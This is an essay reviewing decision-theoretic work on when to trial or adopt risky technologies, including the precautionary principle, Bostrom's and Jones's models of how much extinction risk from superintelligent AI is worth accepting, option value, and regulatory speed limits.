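Perhaps the best reply is to keep the threshold and accept that regulators cannot judge risks one at a time. Small risks add up, so it seems reasonable for the two chemicals to be acceptable separately and unacceptable together. A regulator could keep a running total instead of trying to foresee every future application. But approval would depend partly on the order of applications, and the regulator might reject a valuable product because worse ones had already used up the total risk allowed.

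Buchak would replace the principle with a rule that gives extra weight to worse outcomes without ignoring better ones. Suppose a trial offers a 94 per cent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 6 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0, while refusal guarantees 9. The trial's expected value is 9.4, so it is better than refusal on the usual calculation. A more cautious person might weight the good outcome by the square of its probability, about 0.88, which lowers the trial's value to 8.8 and makes refusal better. If the good outcome were worth 11, the trial would again be better, whereas under maximin refusal would be better however good that outcome was. The rule also ranks options transitively, because it gives each one a single value.

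Buchak argues that people who choose for others without knowing their attitudes to risk should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. That would apply to future generations, who cannot tell us how much risk they would accept. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) concludes that this caution about risk supports the precautionary principle better than an aversion to unknown probabilities does. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is alarming even when the figure is known exactly. But squaring the probability of avoiding catastrophe makes little difference when the risk is very small, and would treat Compton's three in a million as roughly six in a million. Buchak's rule therefore forbids much more than maximizing expected value does only if reasonable people can be far more cautious than that.

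### When refusal is dangerous too

Sunstein's best-known objection is that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precautions it recommends. Reflecting sunlight might cause an unforeseen disaster, but not doing so might leave the world exposed to catastrophic warming, so a rule against anything that could end in catastrophe forbids both. Maximin also gives no guidance when the worst outcomes are equally bad. A critic with enough imagination can think of a way for any precaution to end in catastrophe, although Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic rules out the more far-fetched examples.

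Defenders can reply by restricting the principle to cases with a safe alternative. Gardiner's conditions already do this, because they require an option that guarantees an acceptable outcome. The restricted principle forbids the dangerous option and permits the safe one. A particle collider is a plausible case, and Beyleveld and Brownsword use the Large Hadron Collider as one of their tests. If a collider had a realistic chance of destroying the earth, physicists could leave it switched off, and going without the results seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

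People often disagree about whether refusing a trial is safe. Supporters of modified crops say that refusing them risks famine. Taleb and colleagues compare this argument to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policies. They calculate that the maize the United States turns into ethanol, over 40 per cent of its crop, could feed two-thirds of a billion people. They generally distrust new interventions against existing dangers and would rather remove their causes. On that view, a society that fears warming should cut its emissions before it tries to dim the sun. This is sensible when people can remove the cause, but they cannot stop an asteroid or a natural pandemic by doing less.

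Whether refusal is safe can also change over time. As long as Germany might build a bomb first, giving up the Manhattan Project looked dangerous too. After the German surrender, the alternative to the Trinity test was to continue the war against Japan without the plutonium bomb. That might have killed a great many people, but it did not threaten humanity's survival. The restricted principle therefore gave more reason to refuse the test in July 1945 than three years earlier, provided that ignition of the atmosphere still counted as a realistic threat.

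## The case for counting the cost of waiting

Refusing or postponing a dangerous technology can also harm people, as it could have with the Trinity test. Some writers argue that a society should weigh this harm against the harm a catastrophe might do, and that taking the gamble can then be the better choice.

### No option free of risk

In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) considers technologies that would greatly improve human life if they worked but might end civilisation if they failed. Baum compares the choice to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. A healthy person with enough money would refuse. Someone who is poor and has an illness they cannot afford to treat might reasonably accept, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

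One of Baum's cases is cooling the earth by putting particles into the stratosphere to block some sunlight. The particles fall out within about five to ten years, so people have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped this work, temperatures would rise rapidly while people were still struggling with the first disaster, and Baum thinks the combination could even cause extinction. Such an interruption is quite likely over the centuries that warming could last. Baum cites an estimated 0.1 to 1 per cent annual chance of nuclear war, which comes to between 39 and 99 per cent over 500 years. But without the particles, much of the land could at times become too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors.

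Baum does not think anyone can yet say which course is better. But civilisation could plausibly endure the worst of ordinary warming and still collapse from a sudden jump in temperature. If so, Baum thinks people should put up with the warming, however painful. So counting the cost of waiting does not always favour going ahead.

Baum also asks whether to launch an artificial intelligence that has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, if humanity otherwise has a 60 per cent chance of dying out from something else. On those figures, launching raises the chance of survival from 40 to 50 per cent. But the choice also depends on when the other dangers would strike. If the 60 per cent comes from a constant yearly risk over a thousand years, people could spend a century making the AI safer with only about a 9 per cent chance of dying out from something else in the meantime.

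### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI that far exceeds human abilities. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. A superintelligent system might bring that improvement, or it might kill everyone. Bostrom compares launching such a system to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

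The comparison depends on whose lives count. A *person-affecting* view counts only people who exist now, while an *impersonal* view also counts people who may come to exist. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in this paper and starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching.

Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73 years) minus the median age (a little over 30). Suppose also that a successful launch would keep everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07 per cent a year. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

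This threshold is much lower if the benefit is smaller. If life expectancy rose from 40 to 60 years, launching would lengthen lives on average only if the risk was below 33 per cent. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that the rule is not meant to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out many things that matter. One of them is the possibility of launching later.

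### How long to wait

A patient may do better to postpone an operation until surgeons have improved it. Bostrom's second model calculates how long people should wait before a launch, assuming that safety research reduces the risk by a constant proportion each year.

Let *p* be the current risk and *r* the rate at which it is falling. Waiting another year lowers the risk by about *rp*. But 2.5 per cent of people die each year (call this *m*₀), and each of them loses a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − *p*. There is also a small gain, *m*₁, because people get to live through the year before taking the gamble. It equals the death rate after a successful launch, about 0.07 per cent. Waiting is worthwhile as long as *rp* + *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀(1 − *p*), so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

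*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Very slow and very fast progress on safety both favour an early launch, while progress in between favours the longest waits. When progress is very slow, people die during the wait and the survivors gain hardly any safety. When it is very fast, researchers soon remove most of the danger, so there is little reason to keep waiting. Launching early is far more dangerous when progress is very slow, because people then accept a 50 per cent risk that waiting would barely reduce.

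The best wait also depends on how people value the years they might gain. With a *discount rate* of 3 per cent, each year counts for about 3 per cent less than the one before. This makes centuries of extra life less attractive but hardly reduces the loss from dying soon, so in the 10 per cent case the best wait rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch would be twice as good, discounting instead shortens the best wait, from 9.2 to 6.7 years, because people are impatient for the better life to begin. Even if the later life were infinitely good, people who discounted at 3 per cent should still wait about 3.6 years, because they have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

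Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. This suggests that they value each extra year less than the one before. Bostrom allows for this by raising the total value of a person's years to the power 0.74, a typical figure from research in health economics. Before any discounting, 1,400 years would then be about 14 times as good as 40 years, instead of 35 times. In the example with discounting and a life twice as good, this adjustment lengthens the wait from 6.7 to about 8.4 years and lowers the risk at launch from 25 to 21 per cent, so a large risk can still be acceptable.

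### Pausing when the system exists

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Before anyone can build a superintelligent system, researchers can study only theories and weaker systems. Once the system exists, they can study it in confinement and perhaps use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore assumes that progress will be very rapid for the first weeks or months, fast for about another year, roughly at its earlier rate for several years after that, and then very slow.

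On these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or a few years between building the system and putting it into full use. In some scenarios it is worth hurrying to build the system so that the period of rapid progress starts sooner. Bostrom's summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends heavily on that rapid progress happening. If the finished system proved as hard to study as its predecessors, there would be less reason to hurry.

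The number of people who would die during a pause also depends on how the death rate changes. More people would die if weaker AI systems made wars or biological attacks more likely, and fewer if treatments for ageing arrived before the launch. Bostrom gives the example of a 90 per cent drop in the rate of age-related decline within five years. Postponing the launch for 50 years would then carry no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now.

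Bostrom's last model adds safety tests. The system's initial risk of causing catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Research then lowers the risk, and researchers run a test every time it has fallen by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment.

The average risk falls from 50 per cent at the start to 40 per cent by the first test. Safer systems are more likely to pass, so a pass lowers the estimate to about 24 per cent and a failure raises it to about 64 per cent. At each point the decision-makers can launch or keep working. Bostrom found the best choice for each date and set of beliefs by calculating backwards from the end.

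Under the resulting rule, the launch date depends on test results instead of being fixed in advance. People launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Testing improves the expected outcome, although the tests mostly separate terrible systems from the rest and cannot reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They also help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

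This is close to a graduated trial, except that the tests in the model are harmless. If a test could cause the catastrophe, people would also have to count that danger when deciding whether to run it.

### Longer lives and greater wealth

New technology can also make people richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster economic growth. Suppose that using AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore about 6 per cent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain. Using AI is worthwhile at first, but people should stop once they are so rich that a year of life is worth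 ten times their yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, society should use AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption would be 57 per cent higher and the total risk would be 4 per cent. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, society should not use AI at all in either case.

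When extra consumption loses value this quickly, even infinite wealth has only a limited benefit. Jones also considers a version in which all the risk comes at once. With the extra dollar worth a quarter as much, people should accept at most a 4.9 per cent risk for growth of 10 per cent a year, and 7.1 per cent for immediate infinite consumption. If AI brought the same growth and also halved the death rate, they should accept up to 29 per cent. Extra years of life do not lose value in this model the way extra dollars do, so the case for taking a large risk depends mainly on longer lives, unless extra wealth keeps its value unusually well.

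Jones leaves out the option of delaying AI to make it safer. Houlden (2024) extends the model to include such pauses, and a 2025 correction to the code showed that they are the best choice in some cases.

### Waiting can threaten survival too

Waiting may also have a downside for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose other dangers give humanity a constant hazard rate, and a successful launch would end those dangers. To survive, humanity has to last until the launch and then survive the launch itself. Another year of waiting lowers the chance of lasting that long but raises the chance that the launch, if it happens, succeeds.

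In 2021, Binder used this trade-off to derive a condition for when to launch. As Bostrom summarises it, people should wait while safety is improving proportionally faster than the hazard rate, and launch when the two are equal. If the hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year and research cuts the risk of a launch by 10 per cent a year, they should launch when that risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, this takes about 38 years.

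With the same safety progress, the best time to launch in Bostrom's model was after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19 per cent. The results differ almost entirely because the models count different risks of waiting. Bostrom's counts each person's 2.5 per cent chance of dying in a given year, while Binder's counts a 0.1 per cent chance that everyone dies.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster overall technological progress can make survival more likely. In its basic model, the hazard rate depends on the level of technology. If humanity moves through a dangerous period twice as fast, it spends half as long at each level and faces half the total risk. If it stays forever at any level where the hazard rate is above zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen. Richer societies are also willing to give up more consumption for safety, so the hazard rate may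 rise at first and later fall.

The benefit can be modest. In one of their examples, the hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ahead by ten years of progress raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

The argument works best for state risk, but a trial of a new technology usually adds step risk. If each experiment has a fixed chance of causing catastrophe, doing the same experiments faster leaves the total risk unchanged, whereas never doing the most dangerous ones reduces it. If hurrying makes each experiment more dangerous, faster progress increases the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster progress can raise or lower step risk. The argument also assumes that protective measures keep up with technology. In one of their examples, protective measures improve at a pace that doesn't depend on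 technological progress, and faster progress reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero.

### People who do not exist yet

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today. Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, whereas a patient's death in surgery does not prevent future patients from existing. Häggström also thinks the restriction lets Bostrom avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion by presenting it as merely the result of one view.

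Bostrom had earlier reached a very different conclusion by taking the impersonal view. His later paper summarises *Astronomical Waste* (2003) as showing that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose humanity could last a billion years, all equally valuable. A delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of that future, so it would be worth accepting if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. A delay of a century would be worth accepting if it lowered the risk by more than one in ten million.

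This calculation assumes that humanity is safe while it waits. If the extinction risk is 0.1 per cent a year, a century of waiting carries a total risk of almost 10 per cent, so the delay has to make the launch much safer to be worthwhile. An impersonal view can therefore support a long delay without supporting permanent refusal.

Responding to similar criticism in the online discussion, Bostrom said that the paper does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. The view may be one part of a more complicated one, and philosophers often work out what a single part implies. Bostrom had planned an impersonal analysis too, but left it out because the paper was already long. This defence is reasonable, but it means that anyone who cares about later generations cannot decide when to launch from the paper's results alone.

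Even a little concern for future generations makes a large difference. One participant in the discussion suggested letting people give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the table's 10 per cent case, this would lengthen the wait from 9.4 to about 20 years and lower the risk at launch from 19 to 6 per cent.

Another participant pointed out that Bostrom's first rule treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies like a certainty that 97 per cent of people die. Most people would find the certain deaths appalling, yet they would at least leave survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom answered that killing part of the population might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected number of deaths were the same. That difference may explain why the certain deaths seem so bad, but the risk of losing all future descendants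 remains an additional reason against gambling with everyone's lives.

Some people doubt that the distant future should count so heavily. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that almost nobody would accept a disastrous war now because of calculations about the next billion years, since people cannot predict consequences that far ahead. This is a good objection to most very long forecasts, but it is weaker against concern about extinction, because people can be fairly confident that extinction would be permanent.

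Caring about the future does not always favour caution, though. Jones finds that someone who gives the future more weight should accept less risk if AI only makes people richer. But if AI brings infinite consumption and halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from about 30 per cent to 91 per cent. Births continue at the same rate in this model, so the population grows as people live longer. The comparison is again between using AI now and never using it, and people who could wait for a safer version would have less reason to gamble.

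### Assumed benefits and missing consent

The lifespan of 1,400 years is an assumption, and critics in the discussion questioned it. Medicine might greatly extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that this would justify a longer wait, but said that progress had so far been slow. The models also leave out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude, which a launch might cause.

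The benefits might also go to only a few people. If one person in ten could expect 1,400 more years of life and the rest still had only 40, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. Launching would still raise the average at any risk below 77 per cent, but nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years.

Bostrom acknowledges that if years beyond about seventy add little to a life, the best wait would be significantly longer. But people may think those years add little only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but much weaker evidence of how they would value a thousand extra years.

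Häggström also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Requiring everyone on earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks that a solid majority of the world's population agree. Häggström expects most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, although the essay cites no survey.

Bostrom's comparison with surgery strengthens this objection, since surgeons normally need the patient's consent. Bostrom himself says that old, sick or poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch than young, healthy and comfortable people. But everyone has to share the same launch date, so launching early would expose some people to a danger they would have refused, and launching late would let others die who would have accepted it.

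## When the next trial is worth its risk

People who disagree about a trial often disagree about the chances that the technology is dangerous, that the trial itself will set off a disaster, and that the trial will reveal the danger while people can still stop. They also disagree about how much there is to gain or lose. A small model helps show how these judgements combine and which matter most.

### One trial before full use

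Suppose a technology has a fixed danger with probability *q* and is otherwise safe. A society can refuse the technology, adopt it fully at once, or run one trial first. If the technology is dangerous, the trial causes a catastrophe with probability *e*. If no catastrophe occurs, the trial of a dangerous technology produces a warning with probability *d*, and the society then gives the technology up. A safe technology never produces a warning. Full use gains *B* if the technology is safe and loses *L* if it is dangerous. A catastrophe during the trial also loses *L*. Running the trial loses *c*, which includes whatever people lose while they wait for the result.

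Refusal is worth zero, and adopting at once is worth (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL* on average. A society that tries first still gains *B* from a safe technology, but it can lose *L* in two ways. The trial may set off the catastrophe, or it may miss the danger, in which case full use causes the catastrophe later. Trying first is therefore worth

(1 − *q*)*B* − *q*[*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *d*)]*L* − *c*.

Comparing the three options gives two conditions:

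- Trying first beats adopting at once if *q*(1 − *e*)*dL* > *c*.
- Trying first beats refusing if (1 − *q*)*B* − *c* > *q*[*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *d*)]*L*.

*q*(1 − *e*)*d* is the chance that the trial reveals a real danger and people survive to act on it. If the trial has no drawbacks besides its risk, any such chance makes it better than immediate adoption, even if the trial is fairly dangerous, because full use would have run into the same danger anyway. A trial is much harder to justify over refusal, which avoids the danger completely, so showing that it is safer than full use is not enough reason to run it.

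Suppose a technology has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, a trial has a 1 per cent chance of setting off the catastrophe and otherwise a 90 per cent chance of giving a warning. The trial has no other downside. Of 10,000 such technologies, 1,000 are dangerous. Trials of the dangerous ones cause 10 catastrophes and give warnings for 891 of the other 990. People adopt the remaining 99 by mistake, which brings the total to 109 catastrophes, compared with 1,000 without trials. Trying first therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 1.09 per cent.

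People gain from the 9,000 safe technologies either way. Adopting technologies immediately is worthwhile only if the loss from each catastrophe is less than 9 times the gain from each safe technology (9,000/1,000). Trying them first is worthwhile if the loss is less than about 83 times the gain (9,000/109).

After a clean trial, the largest tolerable ratio of loss to gain is about 91 (9,000/99), because the 10 catastrophes that trials might have caused have been ruled out. If the loss were 87 times the gain, a society should refuse to run the trial. But if somebody else had already run it and it had produced no warning, the society should adopt the technology. So a clean result can justify the next step without showing that running the trial was a good decision.

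### What the trial has to reveal

These results depend heavily on how likely the trial is to give a warning. With the other figures unchanged:

| Chance of a warning (*d*) | Chance of catastrophe | Tolerable ratio of loss to gain before the trial | Tolerable ratio after a clean trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 5.05% | 18 | 18 |
| 90% | 1.09% | 83 | 91 |
| 99% | 0.20% | 452 | 909 |
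| 100% | 0.10% | 900 | no limit |

A trial that cannot warn of a catastrophe gives no reason to proceed. It leaves the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, so if refusing was the best choice before the trial, it still is afterwards. The rehearsal for the Trinity test, for example, could not have shown whether the test would ignite the air, though the rehearsal could not ignite the air either.

A warning also helps only if people act on it. If leaders ignored half of all warnings, *d* would effectively be 45 per cent, and the tolerable ratio would fall from 83 to about 16.

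Even a perfect warning does not remove the danger of the trial itself. Suppose the loss is a million times the gain, as it might be if the loss is extinction and the gain is modest. If the chance *q* that the technology is dangerous is 10 per cent, *e* would have to be below 9 in a million for the trial to be worth its risk, however informative it was. If *e* were higher, people would first have to lower *q* by some safer means, such as the calculations the Los Alamos physicists made before their test.

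Real trials can also give false alarms. If a fifth of safe technologies produced one, people would give up 1,800 of the 9,000 and the tolerable ratio would drop to 66. If instead there were no false alarms but waiting for the result used up a tenth of the gain, the ratio would be about 73. Trying first would then beat adopting at once only if the loss was at least 1.12 times the gain, so for a minor danger it would be better to adopt at once.

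A society can run another trial after a clean one. If the second trial has the same chances as the first, the total risk falls to 0.21 per cent and the tolerable ratio rises to about 430. Each further trial reduces the total risk by less, because the risk from running the first trial remains and already makes up about half of the total. If each trial uses up 1 per cent of the gain and the loss is 50 times the gain, it is worth running three trials and, if all are clean, adopting the technology. The chance that it is dangerous is then about 1 in 9,000, and a fourth trial would reduce the expected gain by more than it reduced the expected loss.

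This calculation assumes that the second trial has an independent chance of detecting what the first one missed. But if the danger appears only above some unknown level of use, or years after exposure, a second trial of the same size and length will probably miss it for the same reason.

### The value of keeping a choice open

A trial is useful because people can still decide against full use after seeing the result. Economists began to study the value of keeping such choices open in the 1970s, in work on land use. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considered natural areas that developers might permanently destroy. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) used the example of a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forest. Both papers found that planners who ignore what they may learn later will make irreversible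 decisions too readily, even if they are not averse to risk.

Suppose a planner wants to dam a valley. The dam will gain 20 if the valley is ordinary and lose 10 if it contains something precious, and the two are equally likely. Building now is therefore worth 5 on average. A ten-year study would settle the question, but the delay would reduce the dam's benefits by 4. A planner who waited would build only if the valley proved ordinary, gaining 16 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 8. So waiting is better, even though building now is worthwhile on average.

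A planner who waited but ignored the study would expect only 1, since the delay lowers the payoff by 4 in either kind of valley. Using the study raises the value of waiting from 1 to 8. This difference of 7 is the *quasi-option value*, the extra value of preserving the valley that comes from being able to learn. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes it from the option value used in investment theory, which is the whole net gain from being able to postpone. Here that gain is 3, the 8 from waiting minus the 5 from building now.

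A large quasi-option value does not always mean people should wait. If the delay reduced the dam's benefits by 12 instead of 4, waiting for the study would be worth only 4, and the planner should build at once. Waiting also gains nothing if people cannot resolve their ignorance, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out.

In the single-trial model, the corresponding value is *q*(1 − *e*)*dL*, or about 9 per cent of the possible loss in the worked example. But the planner could learn about the valley while leaving it alone, whereas the society has to run some risk to learn about the technology.

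### When expected research calls for caution now

Arrow, Fisher and Henry dealt with choices such as whether to build a dam, or with benefits that rise in proportion to the investment. But people often have to decide how much of something to use, such as a chemical that builds up in the soil. If scientists expect to know more about the danger in twenty years, should people use less of the chemical now?

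Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) show in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* that either answer is possible. They compare two societies that use a possibly toxic substance over two periods. Both face the same risk, and the damage grows with the total amount used. But in one society researchers will report on the danger before the second period begins.

That society can adapt to whatever the researchers find, so it expects to be better off later and has less reason to make sacrifices now. But its future is also less predictable, since bad news would force it to cut back sharply and good news would let it use a great deal. That is a reason to be careful now, much as people with unpredictable incomes have a reason to save.

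Which effect is stronger depends on how people value consumption. Let *v*(*x*) be the value of consuming *x*. *Absolute risk aversion*, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, measures how quickly an extra unit loses value as consumption rises. *Absolute prudence*, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes people save. Gollier, Jullien and Treich find that expected research is a reason for less use now if *P* is at least 2*A*.

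In a common family of value functions, the value of an extra unit falls in proportion to *x* to the power −*γ*. Then *A* = *γ*/*x* and *P* = (*γ* + 1)/*x*, so the condition becomes *γ* ≤ 1, which means that an extra dollar must be worth at least half as much to someone twice as rich. Jones's calculations about AI and economic growth used *γ* = 1, which just meets the condition, and *γ* = 2, where the extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much. With *γ* = 2, the prospect of better information would be a reason to use more of the substance now, unless the damage was irreversible.

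In a numerical example with *γ* = 0.5, better information reduces the best first-period consumption from 10 to 4, or to below 2 if people also cannot remove the substance faster than it decays naturally. With *γ* = 2, better information raises consumption if there is no such limit, but can raise or lower it if there is. Estimates of *γ* range from 0.1 to 100, so economists can hardly tell governments with confidence which side of the boundary they are on. The condition is also exact only for certain value functions, or for risks that are small or have only two possible outcomes.

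Caution may still be right when the condition fails. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the condition is sufficient but not necessary for the irreversibility effect, so the case for keeping options open applies more widely than the condition implies. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reaches a similar conclusion, but adds that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

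This dispute matters most for damage that builds up gradually, as with carbon dioxide or asbestos. A catastrophe that ends all later choices is more like the dam, because if we go ahead, there may be nothing left to adjust by the time the research is done.

### Learning by waiting

*Learning by waiting* means finding out about a danger by continuing research while use of the technology stays at the same level. *Learning by doing* means finding out by using the technology more. Physicists could have learned by waiting whether nitrogen would burn, since the measurements at Oak Ridge in the 1950s needed an accelerator but no bomb.

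In the worked example, suppose research would reveal the danger as reliably as the trial, but with no chance of setting off the catastrophe. Research would lower the expected loss by a further *qedL*, or 0.09 per cent of *L*. (The saving includes *d* because a danger that the research missed would cause a catastrophe anyway.) If the loss is 50 times the gain, people should prefer research if its extra cost, including delay, is at most 4.5 per cent of the gain.

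Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that can learn about a new technology's danger only by waiting. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to the new one, which improves faster but may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it tries to switch back, but some cannot and keep suffering damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become.

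A sector should switch when this year's extra output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the chance of a disaster this year, multiplied by the chance of getting stuck and by the present value of the damage and lost output. As years pass without a disaster, people grow more confident that none will come. The least vulnerable sectors therefore switch first, and the pace later increases.

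In their example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 per cent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology would then be stuck with it and suffer damage of one to five times their output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent. By their formula, no sector should switch for about 18 years, half should have switched by about year 35, and all of them a little after year 40.

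If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year instead, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. A more capable technology would do more damage if it went wrong, and its gains in the distant future would be so large that a short delay would lose only a small part of them. Under the formula, the least vulnerable sectors start earlier in this case, after about nine years, but the most vulnerable ones wait longer.

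Private firms would switch to the new technology too soon, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also switch in the wrong order, since disinformation that harms a democracy can be profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some form of *regulatory sandbox* would be better than no regulation. In a sandbox, the government lets the less dangerous sectors use the technology freely and bans it in the others until a set date.

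All this assumes that the timing of a disaster and what people learn from it don't depend on how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can often recognise misuse before a technology is widespread. That seems reasonable for disinformation, but less so for harms that nobody would notice until many people had used the product. They acknowledge that early use may itself teach people something, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans (2024) finds that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

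### Speed limits

Regulators also face firms that know more than they do. Koh and Sanguanmoo (*Robust Technology Regulation*, 2024) consider a regulator who does not know what a firm will learn as it develops a technology. A tax that rises steadily with development can work very badly, because each stage that passes without a disaster makes the firm slightly more optimistic. This can keep it going long after the regulator, given the same information, would have stopped. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the regulator can guarantee a better result by letting the firm develop the technology without extra tax up to a fixed limit and banning development beyond it.

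In that model the firm learns only by doing. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add learning by waiting and make four main assumptions:

- The technology is either good or bad. Using it on a larger scale brings more benefit if it is good and more harm if it is bad.
- The firm can increase the scale or keep it constant, but it can never reduce it.
- Larger scale and more time both bring information, and some side effects may appear only when there has been enough of both. The firm knows everything the regulator knows, and possibly more.
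- The firm is at least as willing to gamble as society is, because it may bear less of the harm or capture more of the gains.

An *adaptive speed limit* sets the largest scale that the firm may reach by each date. The regulator changes future limits as it learns more, and doesn't charge the firm for staying within them. It sets the limits by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information.

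The first theorem is that no other policy guarantees society a better result in the worst case, whatever extra information the firm has and however much it likes risk. The firm may know nothing extra, and then the regulator cannot do better than its own preferred path, so no policy can guarantee more than that path is worth. If the firm does know more, it may go slower than the limit. But a firm that likes risk more than society does will hold back only if it has seen a bad sign or wants to wait for news. Society would want to hold back for the same reason, so it gains from the firm's decision.

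The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep its word. If the technology can have only a finite number of scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both gives the best guarantee and is *time-consistent*. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where it could switch to another that is at least as good in every case and better in some. Any policy with the best guarantee must have the same limits and let the firm reach them without a net penalty. Unlike the adaptive speed limit, a rival policy could also reward the firm for getting closer to the limit, but the regulator would later want to cancel that reward because it would encourage the firm to expand even after bad news.

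Waiting may also give people time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this by letting a bad technology become good at some rate, which may be slower at larger scales. The regulator then has to calculate different limits, but both theorems still hold.

The American rush to larger reactors in the 1960s shows why the speed of scaling up can matter as well as the size reached. A limit on how quickly reactors grew could have made utilities wait for results at each stage, which a cap on size alone would not have done.

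The theorems do not specify a safe pace. The regulator still has to judge how likely the technology is to be bad and how much each stage will reveal, and if those judgments are badly wrong, the limits will be wrong too. The result also assumes the firm is no more cautious than society. A company that fears lawsuits might abandon a useful medicine at the first bad sign, which would not necessarily benefit patients. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them.

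With hindsight, they also think the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them. This is some evidence about the systems developers have already built. But a trial that causes no harm always makes the technology look safer afterwards, so it cannot show on its own that the risk was worth taking beforehand.

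### Learners that can decline to act

Computer programs that learn by trial and error face a similar problem. Most learning methods try every option at least once, on the assumption that later gains can make up for early mistakes. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies the case where later gains may not make up for a mistake and the program has nobody to ask for help.

In each round the program meets a new situation and either follows an existing routine or does nothing. Doing nothing is safe but provides no information. Following the routine gains at most 1 and works well in familiar situations, but its losses in unfamiliar ones have no limit. The program can rely on similar situations having similar results, so the result worsens at no more than a fixed rate, *K*, as situations become less familiar.

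Liaw and Plaut first prove that some caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance from the familiar is infinite, a program that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. The proof uses a routine that gains 1 minus *K* times the distance.

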